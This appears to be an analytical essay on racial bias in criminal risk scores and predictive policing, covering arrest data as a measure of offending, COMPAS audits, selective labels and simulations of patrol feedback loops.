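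For a risk model, differences in arrest rates between cities may matter more than the average rate. Suppose a man in Memphis and a man in Nashville each have a 40% chance of committing one simple assault that comes to the attention of the police. At the arrest rates above, the chance of an arrest is about 10% for the man in Memphis and 22% for the man in Nashville. A statewide model that included the city could predict both figures correctly and still wrongly rate the man in Nashville as more dangerous. Differences between offences create a similar problem. Only about a quarter of rapes in the data led to an arrest, so a model trained on arrests could underestimate the danger from people likely to commit rape compared with those likely to commit assault.

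### Drugs and other offences that police discover

Arrests appear to reflect offending less closely for drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) quotes figures in which Black people accounted for 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of users of illegal drugs. That implies 2.9 times as many arrests per user among Black people as among everyone else ((29 / 71) / (12.5 / 87.5)). The paper also cites a finding that Black and White people are equally likely to use marijuana, but that police arrest Black people for possessing it about twice as often.

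These comparisons count users rather than offences. Someone who uses drugs daily, or buys them on the street, gives the police more chances to make an arrest than someone who uses them occasionally at home. Drug arrests also include arrests for selling. The ratio of 2.9 therefore may not measure how differently police would treat people who behave the same way. Even so, the gap is large, and there is no survey evidence like that for violence to suggest that drug arrests match drug offending.

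Traffic offences, which accounted for most of the gap between Black and White defendants in Wisconsin, have a similar weakness. A model that predicts any new arrest combines offences for which the records probably overstate Black people's relative offending with others for which they may be fairly accurate or understate it. These errors are much more complex than those Ceccon and colleagues created by flipping labels at random.

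Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite a meta-analysis that found, with strong consistency, that police were more likely to arrest Black suspects than White ones. This is compatible with the NIBRS results because the meta-analysis covers police decisions about suspects, while NIBRS also includes offenders whom police never found. Police could be more likely to arrest the Black suspects they meet and still solve a smaller share of the crimes committed in Black neighbourhoods.

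There is far more evidence on arrests than on how they affect risk scores. In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) reviewed research on racial differences in arrest as a measure of crime. They found that most tests of risk tools in effect treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending. Biased arrest records could bias a tool in several ways, but few researchers have tried to measure by how much.

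### Scoring people by their estimated offences

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) made one of the few attempts to quantify the effect, in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*. They sampled 10,000 people from the court records of Harris County, Texas, for 1992 to 2012 and used public formulas to calculate four risk scores for each person. Two of the scores come from the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial. One predicts any new arrest and the other predicts a new violent arrest. The remaining two scores come from the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument and OGRS3, a British tool that predicts reconviction.

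The researchers first matched Black and White people of the same sex, in the same broad age group and with similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. As expected, their scores were close. They then added estimates of the offences for which police had arrested nobody. For each offence and group,

offences = arrests / share of offences leading to arrest.

The shares came from the national drug and victim surveys. For example, if a group had 100 drug arrests and the share was 5%, the formula would give 2,000 offences, 1,900 of them missing from the records. Zilka and colleagues distributed the missing offences at random among the group's members, with more going to people who had more arrests for that type of offence. Finally, they matched people again, this time on total estimated offences.

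The table shows how much higher Black people's scores were than those of the matched White people, as a percentage of each tool's range.

| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8 | 10.7 |

On the Public Safety Assessment's scale from 1 to 6, a gap of 7.1% is about a third of a point. On the Virginia tool, a gap of 10.7% is about half a point. Differences of this size would change the risk category of some people but not most.

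The method almost guarantees the direction of the result. If police make more arrests per offence in one group, its members will have longer records than other people who have committed the same number of offences, and all four tools give higher scores to people with longer records. The study adds an estimate of the size of the gap, which depends on several uncertain figures. National arrest rates may not apply to Harris County. The drug survey measures arrests per person who offended during a year, not per offence. The results in the table also assume that people with an arrest record committed all the estimated offences and people never arrested committed none.

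Zilka and colleagues varied several of these assumptions. The gap between Black and White people changed little when they assigned fewer of the offences to people with records, or when they changed how closely the missing offences followed past arrests. It roughly doubled when they multiplied the arrest rates for Black people by five. They did not test a smaller racial difference in arrest rates, so the study doesn't show how much the gap would shrink if the surveys exaggerated that difference.

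For Hispanic people, the gap after matching on estimated offences was below 1% of the range on all four scores, but it varied considerably when the researchers changed their assumptions. This is weak evidence of equal treatment. The victim survey had too few Hispanic offenders for a separate estimate, so the researchers used the arrest rates of White people for every offence except drugs and driving under the influence, which removed most of any difference before the comparison was made.

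The study compares people with similar past offending. To measure how far the scores overstate future offending, researchers would need a record of each person's later offences, including those that police missed.

### The gap in COMPAS scores

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tried to isolate the effect of race on COMPAS scores. They used ProPublica's file of 60,789 scores from Broward County and compared Black people with everyone else. One method gave more weight to people whose characteristics were unusual for their group, to make the two groups similar overall. Another matched individuals with similar characteristics, and a third, called a causal forest, used many decision trees to compare people within small, similar groups. The estimated gap ranged from 12 to 19 points, and they attribute it to race itself.

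The study describes the gap as a risk score 12% to 19% higher. However, its weighting and matching methods compare high-risk with low-risk labels, so the figure would be the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of each group labelled high risk. The figure also covers more than reoffending, since a third of the scores in the file predict whether someone will fail to appear in court.

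Calling the gap bias assumes that the people compared were alike in everything that should affect their scores. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that they controlled for criminal history, but their published list of variables does not include it. The list covers age, sex, marital status, language, legal and custody status, the agency and a few administrative details. A man with six previous arrests could therefore count as similar to a man with none.

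Suppose a tool ignores race and labels 60% of people with long criminal records high risk, but only 20% of people with short ones. If half of Black people and 30% of others have long records, the tool will label 40% of Black people and 32% of others high risk. Researchers who compared the two groups without accounting for criminal history would attribute this 8-point gap to race.

Some of that gap could still be unfair if heavier policing partly caused the long records, but the estimate can't separate this from a real difference in past offending. The controls also include a recommended level of supervision, which presumably follows from the score, so holding it constant would tend to hide part of the gap. The problems bias the estimate in opposite directions, so the gap between people who really were similar could be smaller or larger than the published range.

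Later in the article, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai refer to the same figures as a gap in recidivism rates between Black and White people. But the figures describe scores, and the comparison group includes Hispanic people and others. They also cite another study that found an 11-point racial gap in pretrial detention, and take the similarity as a strong indication that biased arrests explain the gap in COMPAS. The similarity is weak evidence of a shared cause, because judges decide on detention, whereas a tool produces the scores.

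Testing for label bias would require comparing the scores with offending, which the file does not record. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. The surveys they cite support their position on drug use, but they don't discuss the victim survey, which suggests a higher rate of violent offending among Black people.

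### When another input makes a model worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding every available input to a model, as developers often do, can make it worse when it predicts arrest as a substitute for offending. They recommend leaving out an input if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, it is related to arrest in one direction and to offending in the other.

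The main example compares two hypothetical districts, each with 1,000 residents. In both, 500 people offend in every period and 500 never do. Each period, police arrest half the offenders in the heavily policed district and a fifth of those in the lightly policed one. After one period, 750 residents of the heavily policed district have no record, and 250 of them are offenders. In the lightly policed district, 900 have no record, and 400 of them are offenders.

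| Residents with no arrest so far | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 750 | 900 |
| Share who will offend in the next period | 33% | 44% |
| Share whom police will arrest in the next period | 17% | 9% |

Where police are more likely to detect offences, a clean record is stronger evidence that a person does not offend. Residents of the heavily policed district who have no record are therefore less likely to offend than people without a record elsewhere, but police are almost twice as likely to arrest them. A model that includes district as a variable will give them the higher score.

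Adding the district to a model that already uses previous arrests raises the AUC for new arrests from 0.65 to 0.70 but lowers the AUC for new offences from 0.68 to 0.64. A developer would see only the improvement, because nobody records new offences in full. Collecting more rows would make the developer more confident in the model that is worse at predicting offences.

The advice depends on how offending varies between the districts. If more than about 615 of the 1,000 people in the heavily policed district were offenders, its residents with no record would also be more likely to offend, and the district would be a useful input. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues argue that the link between geography and criminal behaviour may be weak enough to justify leaving geography out. An agency would need local evidence, such as a victim survey, to know how offending varies, because arrests can't show this.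 The example also assumes that patrols stay the same, although police may move them in response to earlier arrests or a model's predictions.

Li and colleagues found that adding neighbourhood data in Wisconsin narrowed the gaps in error rates between Black and White defendants, but they measured errors against court records. The same data could have made the scores better or worse as a measure of offending.

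### Defendants whose outcomes nobody sees

The records also lack outcomes for detained defendants, a problem called selective labels, because nobody can observe how they would have behaved if released. A judge might release a man with a long record because his employer came to court to support him, and the man might then cause no trouble. The data would include his record and his good conduct but not the employer's support, so a model trained on the data could underestimate the risk from detained men with similar records.

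In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) estimated these missing outcomes using 595,186 cases involving Black and White defendants in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Courts there assigned bail judges by rota, so judges working at the same court and time saw similar defendants, but some judges released many more of them than others did.

Arnold and colleagues used differences in leniency among 268 judges to estimate what share of Black and White defendants would commit misconduct, meaning missing a court date or being rearrested, if judges released everyone. Suppose one judge releases 60% of defendants, and 20% of those released commit misconduct. A more lenient judge releases 80%, and the misconduct rate is 28%. A straight line through these two points gives a rate of 36% for a judge who releases everyone. Arnold and colleagues fitted straight lines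 and more flexible curves separately for Black and White defendants. The most flexible version gave misconduct rates of 34.6% for White defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

They then trained a machine-learning model on data about the released defendants, excluding race, ethnicity and gender, and set its threshold so that it recommended releasing 73% of all defendants, the same share that the judges released. The model recommended release 8 percentage points more often for White defendants than for Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. This accounts for about three-quarters of the overall 10.4-point gap in recommendations. A simpler model based on a widely used pretrial tool had a similar gap of 6.7 points.

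The published estimates also imply roughly how often the machine-learning model recommended release for each kind of defendant.

| Defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 65% | 49% |
| Would not commit misconduct | 85% | 83% |

Most of the 8-point gap therefore comes from defendants who would miss court or have a new arrest. The model recommended release for a much larger share of the White defendants in this group. Among defendants who would do neither, the gap was two or three points, and Arnold and colleagues found that it was statistically significant only when the model recommended releasing far fewer people.

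Whether the gap amounts to discrimination depends on the definition. Arnold and colleagues count any difference between people with the same potential for misconduct as discrimination, even if it results from accurate predictions. Chouldechova's identity implies that an accurate score will usually produce such differences when base rates differ, and the estimated base rates here are 9 points apart. Someone who judges a tool by its calibration could accept the same estimates without calling the gap discrimination.

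Missing outcomes had little effect on the measured gap, which was only 1.2 points smaller when the researchers used released defendants alone. That difference was on the edge of statistical significance. But New York judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants, so most outcomes were known. In a court that detained most people, the researchers would have to extend the curves much further beyond the data. Both calculations also used the same model, which was trained only on released defendants.

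The method can't correct label bias. It estimates how many detained defendants police would have rearrested if released, and police might arrest people in some groups or places more readily than others. Missed court dates are less affected by where officers patrol, but the study combines them with rearrests as misconduct.

### Can a better algorithm make up for unequal records?

Mayson (2018), a law professor, argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that changing the algorithm does not address the real problem. Critics of risk assessment usually want to remove inputs closely related to race, adjust the algorithm so that its predictions are more equal, or stop using algorithms altogether. Mayson calls these strategies superficial at best and counterproductive at worst. All prediction uses the past as a guide to the future, so if the past was unequal, the predictions will be too. This applies to judges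 as much as to algorithms. If groups A and B offended equally often but A was arrested more often, a judge who relied on arrest records would also conclude that A was more dangerous.

The work of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggests that removing an input can be more than a superficial change. If the input is related to arrests and offending in opposite directions, removing it can make a model more accurate about offending. But the reason to remove it is its relation to offending, which can differ from its relation to race. Removing every input that correlates with race could also discard useful information and, as with the pooled models discussed earlier, leave some groups with badly calibrated scores.

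Another response is to change which arrests count. Zilka and colleagues recommend giving less weight to arrests for offences such as drug possession, where the chance of arrest is likely to differ most between groups. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai would avoid using drug arrests to predict reoffending at all. Both proposals fit the evidence that arrests for violence are the better measure of offending. But violent rearrests are less common, so a model would have fewer of them to learn from, which is a particular difficulty for small groups. Changing which arrests count also would not remove differences between cities like Memphis and Nashville.

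Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also defend adjusting the predictions themselves. If arrests exaggerate one group's offending, they argue, a model that looks less accurate when tested on arrests may be more accurate about crime. The adjustment would then not reduce public safety, provided it was no larger than the bias in the arrests. Their reasoning is sound. In the example of the two groups, giving both an average score of 16% would make the model worse at predicting arrests but better at comparing the groups' offending.

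However, their own experiment doesn't show an adjustment of the right size. They used data on 6,216 people from Broward County and required the model to label equal shares of Black people and others high risk. In the test results, the share labelled high risk fell from 35% to 2% among Black people and from 13% to 1% among the others. The model became fairer by this measure mainly because it labelled almost nobody high risk. Among people recorded as reoffending, the number labelled high risk fell from 155 to 12 of the 262 Black people and from 55 to 8 of the 179 others.

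This would be a more accurate picture of offending only if the arrests were almost worthless as evidence. A different rule, which aimed for equal error rates, had a milder effect, reducing the share labelled high risk from 48% to 25% among Black people and from 22% to 10% among others. That is still a large reduction for both groups, whereas a correction for racial bias in arrests should mainly change how the groups compare with each other.

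Choosing the right size of adjustment requires estimating how the chance of arrest differs between groups for the offences and places the model covers. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that police incident data alone can't provide this estimate, and suggest combining them with victim surveys, self-reports and other police records. They also warn that correcting arrest data without understanding how race, offending and arrest are related could increase the disparities. For example, lowering every Black defendant's score by the same amount might offset an excess of drug arrests, but in a city where police solve few robberies, it would reduce scores that were already too low.

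## Simulations of policing guided by past arrests

When police use arrest records to decide where to patrol, their later arrests depend partly on earlier forecasts. Software uses the locations of past crimes to forecast crime in small areas, then marks the areas with the highest forecasts. Officers spend more time in those areas and record offences there, such as drug possession, that they would have missed elsewhere. The new records go into the next forecast, which may rate the same areas higher again, a process researchers call a feedback loop.

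Crimes that officers discover themselves drive the feedback loop, because they enter the records only where officers go. Victims can report other crimes, such as burglary, from any street, whether or not officers patrol it.

### Three rounds of patrols with equal crime

Suppose areas A and B have the same amount of crime, but past enforcement has left 60 records in A and 40 in B. In each round, the police have 100 patrols, and every ten patrols in either area discover one offence. The table shows the records in A and B under two ways of assigning patrols, with A's share in brackets.

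| | Patrols in proportion to records | All patrols to the area with more records |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 / 40 (60%) | 60 / 40 (60%) |
| After round 1 | 66 / 44 (60%) | 70 / 40 (64%) |
| After round 2 | 72 / 48 (60%) | 80 / 40 (67%) |
| After round 3 | 78 / 52 (60%) | 90 / 40 (69%) |

Proportional patrols preserve the initial gap between A and B, and the new records don't show that the areas are alike. Sending every patrol to the area with the most records widens the gap. If the original 100 records then expire, the file from proportional patrols contains 18 records from A and 12 from B, so A's share is still 60%. The file from sending every patrol to one area contains 30 records from A and none from B.

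Reports from victims reduce the imbalance between the areas. If victims also report 10 crimes in each area per round, the proportional file has 76 and 54 records after one round. A's share falls to 58% and keeps falling towards 50% in later rounds.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied a commercial forecasting method to drug crime in Oakland, California. The method came from PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, which had published its formula. For each square on a map,

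forecast rate = background rate + sum over past crimes of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime).

Here θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly the effect fades. With invented values of θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1, a crime yesterday adds 0.027 crimes a day to the forecast, and a crime 30 days ago adds 0.0015. The formula uses no information about residents, so race can affect the forecast only through the places where police recorded crimes.

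Lum and Isaac estimated drug use in Oakland independently of police data by combining an artificial population matching the city's demographics with the National Survey on Drug Use and Health. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but the drug arrests police recorded in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where residents were mostly non-White and poor. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

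Lum and Isaac then ran the formula for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square for extra patrols. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. This part of the study involved no feedback, so the disparity in patrols came from the imbalance in the existing records.

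To add feedback, the simulation increased recorded crime by 20% wherever the formula sent patrols and included the extra crimes in later forecasts. The forecasts for targeted squares kept rising relative to those for other squares. But recorded crime in a targeted square could never exceed 1.2 times the original figure, so the simulation does not show the gap growing without limit.

Critics objected to the study's choice of data. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol said that it did not forecast drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The study therefore tests what the formula does with drug records, not what PredPol's customers were using. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the researchers replied that they chose drug crime because they had a survey to compare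 with the records. They also explained that their "arrests" were crime reports, some of which led to no arrest.

Another objection was that the survey estimates place drug crime where users live. HRDAG answered that about 65% of the records concerned possession and that most drug use happens indoors. This supports using the estimates to map drug use, but patrols mostly find drugs outdoors. Even if patrols were spread evenly, they might record more drug crime in areas where people use or sell drugs on the street.

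### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled the feedback loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Their model has one officer, two areas, and an urn containing a ball for each past record, coloured by area. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

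If the areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of patrols in A is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With 60 and 40 balls, the average share is 60% and the standard deviation is 5 points. With 6 and 4, the average is the same but the standard deviation is 15 points. So the initial gap persists on average, and when records are few, chance in the first rounds can create a much larger, lasting gap in either direction.

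If the rates differ at all, the result is more extreme. Ensign and colleagues proved that if each visit has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, B eventually gets all the patrols, though this can take a very long time. Without random variation, A's records grow in proportion to B's raised to the power 10/11. If the two areas start with equal records, B's must grow about 2,000-fold before B gets two-thirds of the patrols. Discarding old records speeds up the shift.

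They also ran the urn with Lum and Isaac's data. The two areas with the most recorded drug crime started with 609 and 379 balls. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 57% of patrols. When only discovered crimes added balls to the urn, it ended up with all the patrols.

Adding crimes that residents reported, weighted equally with those police discovered, made the error much smaller. Solving the model's equation for these two areas gives the first a long-run share of 60%, which is 3 points too high. Equal weight may still overstate the role of discovered crimes in ordinary police data. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report around 80% of the crimes that come to police attention, and officers on the scene report about 6%. With a weight of 6% for discovered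 crimes, the model's error would be about 0.2 points. The feedback loop is therefore mainly a danger for offences such as drug possession, which few people report.

PredPol's formula was less stable than the urn model. Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of patrols 300 times, training the formula on the previous 180 days of records. The forecasts varied widely between runs and appeared prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many reported crimes.

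### Correcting the records for patrols

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discovered crimes before they reach the model. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the agency drops 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. In the first round of the earlier example, officers discover six crimes in A and four in B. The agency keeps 40% of A's and 60% of B's, an average of 2.4 from each. A's share falls slightly, to 59.5%, and approaches 50% as new records replace old ones. With this filter, the urn settled at the right shares and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around them.

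To apply the filter, an agency must know how likely it was to patrol each area and whether officers discovered each crime or the public reported it. Every area must also have some chance of being patrolled. If A gets every patrol, the filter discards everything officers discover there, and officers discover nothing in B, so the records never change. An agency that always patrols its top-ranked squares has this problem.

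The correction also assumes that a patrol discovers crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers in A search more people and record twice as many offences per patrol as in B, A's share of the corrected records will settle at 67% even though crime is equal, because the method adjusts only for where officers go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might fail if reported and discovered crimes don't follow true crime rates, and they leave the case of cities with many areas for later work.

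### Three forecasting methods in Baltimore

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore's crime records to compare PredPol with hot spots policing, an older practice that maps recent crimes and sends officers where they cluster. Neither Oakland study made this comparison. The Baltimore study represented hot spots policing by kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on the map at each past crime and adds up the bumps. One version used the last month of crimes, and the other used at least a year, as PredPol did.

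Each simulation covered 300 days from 1 January 2019, and the researchers averaged 20 runs for each of eight scenarios. The scenarios varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and whether the records included public reports. In scenarios with public reports, each crime had a 40% chance of being reported. With k officers in a neighbourhood, the chance of detecting a crime there was 1 − 0.5^k, or 50% with one officer and 75% with two.

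Two of the four fairness measures compared Black and White neighbourhoods, one by their average share of officers and the other by that share relative to their share of crime. The remaining two used the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every neighbourhood has the same figure, to measure inequality among all neighbourhoods in officers and in officers per crime.

| Measure | PredPol fairest | PredPol worsened | One-month map worsened | Long-term map worsened |
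|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police share, Black and White | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Police share relative to crime, Black and White | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Officers, all neighbourhoods | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Officers per crime, all neighbourhoods | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

PredPol was the fairest method overall and detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. But its fairness declined fastest on both neighbourhood measures, and its racial gap in police share relative to crime changed fastest in most scenarios. By the last day, the long-term map detected the most crimes in six scenarios. Semsar and colleagues warn that the ranking could change in a longer simulation.

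For police share alone, they report that racial bias changed fastest with the one-month map in five scenarios. That count includes both widening and narrowing gaps. The one-month map's gap widened in only two scenarios, so it narrowed in at least three of the five.

The long-term map may have changed slowly partly because of how the simulation was set up. All the methods started with a history in which police knew of every crime, and each new day's records count for less when added to a long history. None of the eight scenarios kept the records complete throughout, so the effect of feedback can't be separated from real changes in crime during 2019.

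### Why Baltimore and Oakland differ

Like the earlier studies, the Baltimore study found that patrols tend to concentrate over time. But with records of all crimes, PredPol's patrols mostly drifted towards White neighbourhoods, such as Mount Vernon and Canton. With records of aggravated assaults only, the patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods. The racial gaps narrowed in some scenarios, whereas the urn model predicts a steady drift to one area.

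The gap could have narrowed without the loop correcting itself. If patrols start out concentrated in Black neighbourhoods and drift towards White ones, the gap shrinks until the two are equal and then grows in the other direction. Semsar and colleagues suspect this would have happened in a longer run, but they did not test it.

The two cities' results conflict less than they seem to. Lum and Isaac used drug offences, most of which police discover themselves, while the Baltimore data cover serious offences such as assault, burglary and theft. Lum and Isaac also compared the police records with a survey. Semsar and colleagues treated the police records as a complete list of crimes, so their measures cannot show whether those records already exaggerated crime in Black neighbourhoods. The Baltimore study is good evidence that the direction of the drift depends on the crimes in the data, but it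 doesn't show that forecasts there would be free of the problem found in Oakland.

Semsar and colleagues also describe a 2022 simulation by Chapman and colleagues that is similar to the example with equal crime. The researchers spread crimes at random over a map and sent police to the ten areas with the highest forecasts. Clear hot spots formed within 48 days, but none formed when the researchers removed the feedback.

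### What the simulations assume about victims and officers

A simulation can isolate a mechanism because its author knows the true crime rate, which no police force knows. Its results for a real city depend on assumptions about who reports crime and what officers do on patrol.

The Baltimore study gave every neighbourhood the same 40% reporting rate, and the urn model assumes that reports follow true crime, but real reporting rates vary. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research that found residents were more willing to report crimes if they considered the police legitimate, and that people in poorer neighbourhoods, mainly men, were less willing. Semsar and colleagues summarise a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which the model used only victims' reports and had no feedback from patrols. It still forecast too few hot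 spots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes. Replacing arrests with victims' reports can therefore weaken the feedback loop but leave label bias in the forecasts, or even introduce it.

Trust can also change during a simulation. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a model of Bolivia, makes crime reporting depend on trust in institutions and counts actual and reported crimes separately. A policy that improves trust can therefore raise recorded crime without any increase in victims. None of the Oakland or Baltimore simulations includes this effect.

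The simulations also leave out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, victims in a targeted area may report fewer crimes, which would counteract the feedback loop. Field trials suggest the effect is uncertain. In Philadelphia, marked police cars in forecast areas reduced property crime by 31%, but this amounted to about three crimes in three months, according to the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant effect.

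In the simulations, an officer in a flagged area discovers more crime, but the real number of new records also depends on what officers choose to do there. The Markup (2023), a news organisation, asked 38 police departments what they told officers to do at forecast locations, and some suggested sitting in the car and doing paperwork. That would produce hardly any new records. Officers who treated everyone in the area as a suspect would produce many more than in the simulations.

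### Did predictive patrols change who was arrested?

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. An algorithm selected the boxes on randomly chosen days and a police analyst selected them on the others, but officers did not know which. The arrests are combined across the three divisions, with one division's algorithm days scaled up to match its analyst days.

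| Arrests | Black | Latino | White | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole divisions, analyst days | 41% | 45% | 14% | 5,470 |
| Whole divisions, algorithm days | 41% | 46% | 13% | 5,325 |
| Target boxes, analyst days | 49% | 40% | 12% | 169 |
| Target boxes, algorithm days | 56% | 34% | 10% | 326 |

Across whole divisions, the racial mix of arrests was almost identical. Inside the boxes, the Black share was 7 percentage points higher on algorithm days. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few arrests the test could easily miss a moderate effect. Arrests in the boxes also nearly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this increase to the algorithm choosing places with more crime, which is consistent with their finding that arrests per reported crime were similar or lower.

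The trial compares an algorithm with an analyst, so it can't show whether both sent officers to the wrong places. It hardly tests the feedback loop either, because the algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which mostly come from victims, and because crimes were added to the same history whether the algorithm or the analyst directed patrols that day. The researchers had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. They also had an interest in the result, since The Markup (2021) identifies the study as the work of PredPol's founders.

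The Markup's investigation covered 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 American cities and counties. The most heavily targeted neighbourhoods had larger shares of Black and Latino residents than their jurisdictions as a whole. In 20 jurisdictions, most White residents lived in neighbourhoods with no forecasts or fewer than the median, but most Black residents did in only four. These findings show who lived where the software sent patrols, but not whether the forecasts exceeded actual crime there.

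In the eleven departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same on days with and without a forecast. This may be because officers often ignored the forecasts or did little when they arrived, but almost no department released records of how officers responded. Neither field study found a change in the racial mix of arrests, and neither followed a model trained on drug arrests over several years, the case in which the simulations predict the greatest harm.

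### Forecasting in use in 2026

Police use fewer stand-alone forecasting products than they did a decade ago. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and the company later renamed itself Geolitica. SoundThinking, best known for its gunshot detectors, took over Geolitica's clients and now sells forecasting as part of a wider set of police software, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026. Forecasts of where crime may happen and who may be involved in it also appear in real-time crime centres, which combine camera feeds and other data for officers.

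The R Street Institute, a think tank, favours risk terrain modelling, an open method that forecasts crime from features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. Because these features don't change when officers make an arrest, the method should respond less to each new record. But developers use recorded crimes to work out which features matter, so uneven enforcement can still affect the forecasts.

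Some well-known lists of people at risk of offending have ended, including Chicago's in 2019 and one in Pasco County, Florida, after a legal settlement in 2024. Forecasts about individuals continue in other forms. In September 2026, a post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page described the news site 404 Media's investigation of US Border Patrol units that analyse people's financial activity and other data. The units pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. A model trained on what officers found in those stops would have no outcomes for drivers the police did not stop.

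## Audits of risk tools in courts, prisons and probation

Researchers who simulate crime data know the true crime rate, but auditors have only the scores that a tool gave real people and what police or courts later recorded about them. The best-known audit covers COMPAS, which officials in Broward County, Florida, used mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Defendants booked into jail answered a questionnaire, and the software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10.

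### COMPAS in Broward County

In May 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported in *Machine Bias* that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate for White defendants. They compared scores from 2013 and 2014 with new charges over the next two years and counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk. The table uses the counts ProPublica published with the article. The last column is the total minus Black and White defendants, and includes Hispanic, Asian and Native American defendants.

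| | Black | White | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 | 1,064 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 36% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 19% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 58% |
| Reoffended, among scores of 5 or more | 63% | 59% | 56% |
| Reoffended, among scores of 1 to 4 | 35% | 29% | 29% |

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, defended the tool on its predictive value. Among defendants with higher scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants reoffended, so a higher score indicated a similar likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Both sides' calculations were correct, because under Chouldechova's identity a tool with predictive values this close cannot also have equal error rates when base rates differ this much.

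The company also objected that counting medium scores (5 to 7) as higher risk inflated the false positive rate, according to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*. A lower threshold raises that rate, but it doesn't explain the difference between the groups. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants who did not reoffend were still three times as likely as White ones to have a high score.

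The table shows that 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants with a higher score reoffended. ProPublica's reply to Northpointe wrongly concludes that a White defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black one. It relies on the likelihood ratio, which is the share of reoffenders with a higher score divided by the share of non-reoffenders with one. This ratio is 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for White defendants. Multiplying it by the group's odds of reoffending, which are 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants, gives the odds for a defendant with a higher score, and these convert to the 63% and 59% in the table.

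The dataset also contains too many reoffenders. ProPublica meant to follow everyone for two years, but it dropped people with a shorter follow-up only if they had not reoffended. Correcting this lowers the overall two-year rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). That implies about 1,000 of the 7,214 people should have been excluded. The base rates in the table, which many later studies also use, are therefore too high. The correction doesn't change the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and it barely changes the false negative rates. It does change predictive values. If the error rates stay the same, the share of higher scorers who reoffended falls from 61% to about 52%.

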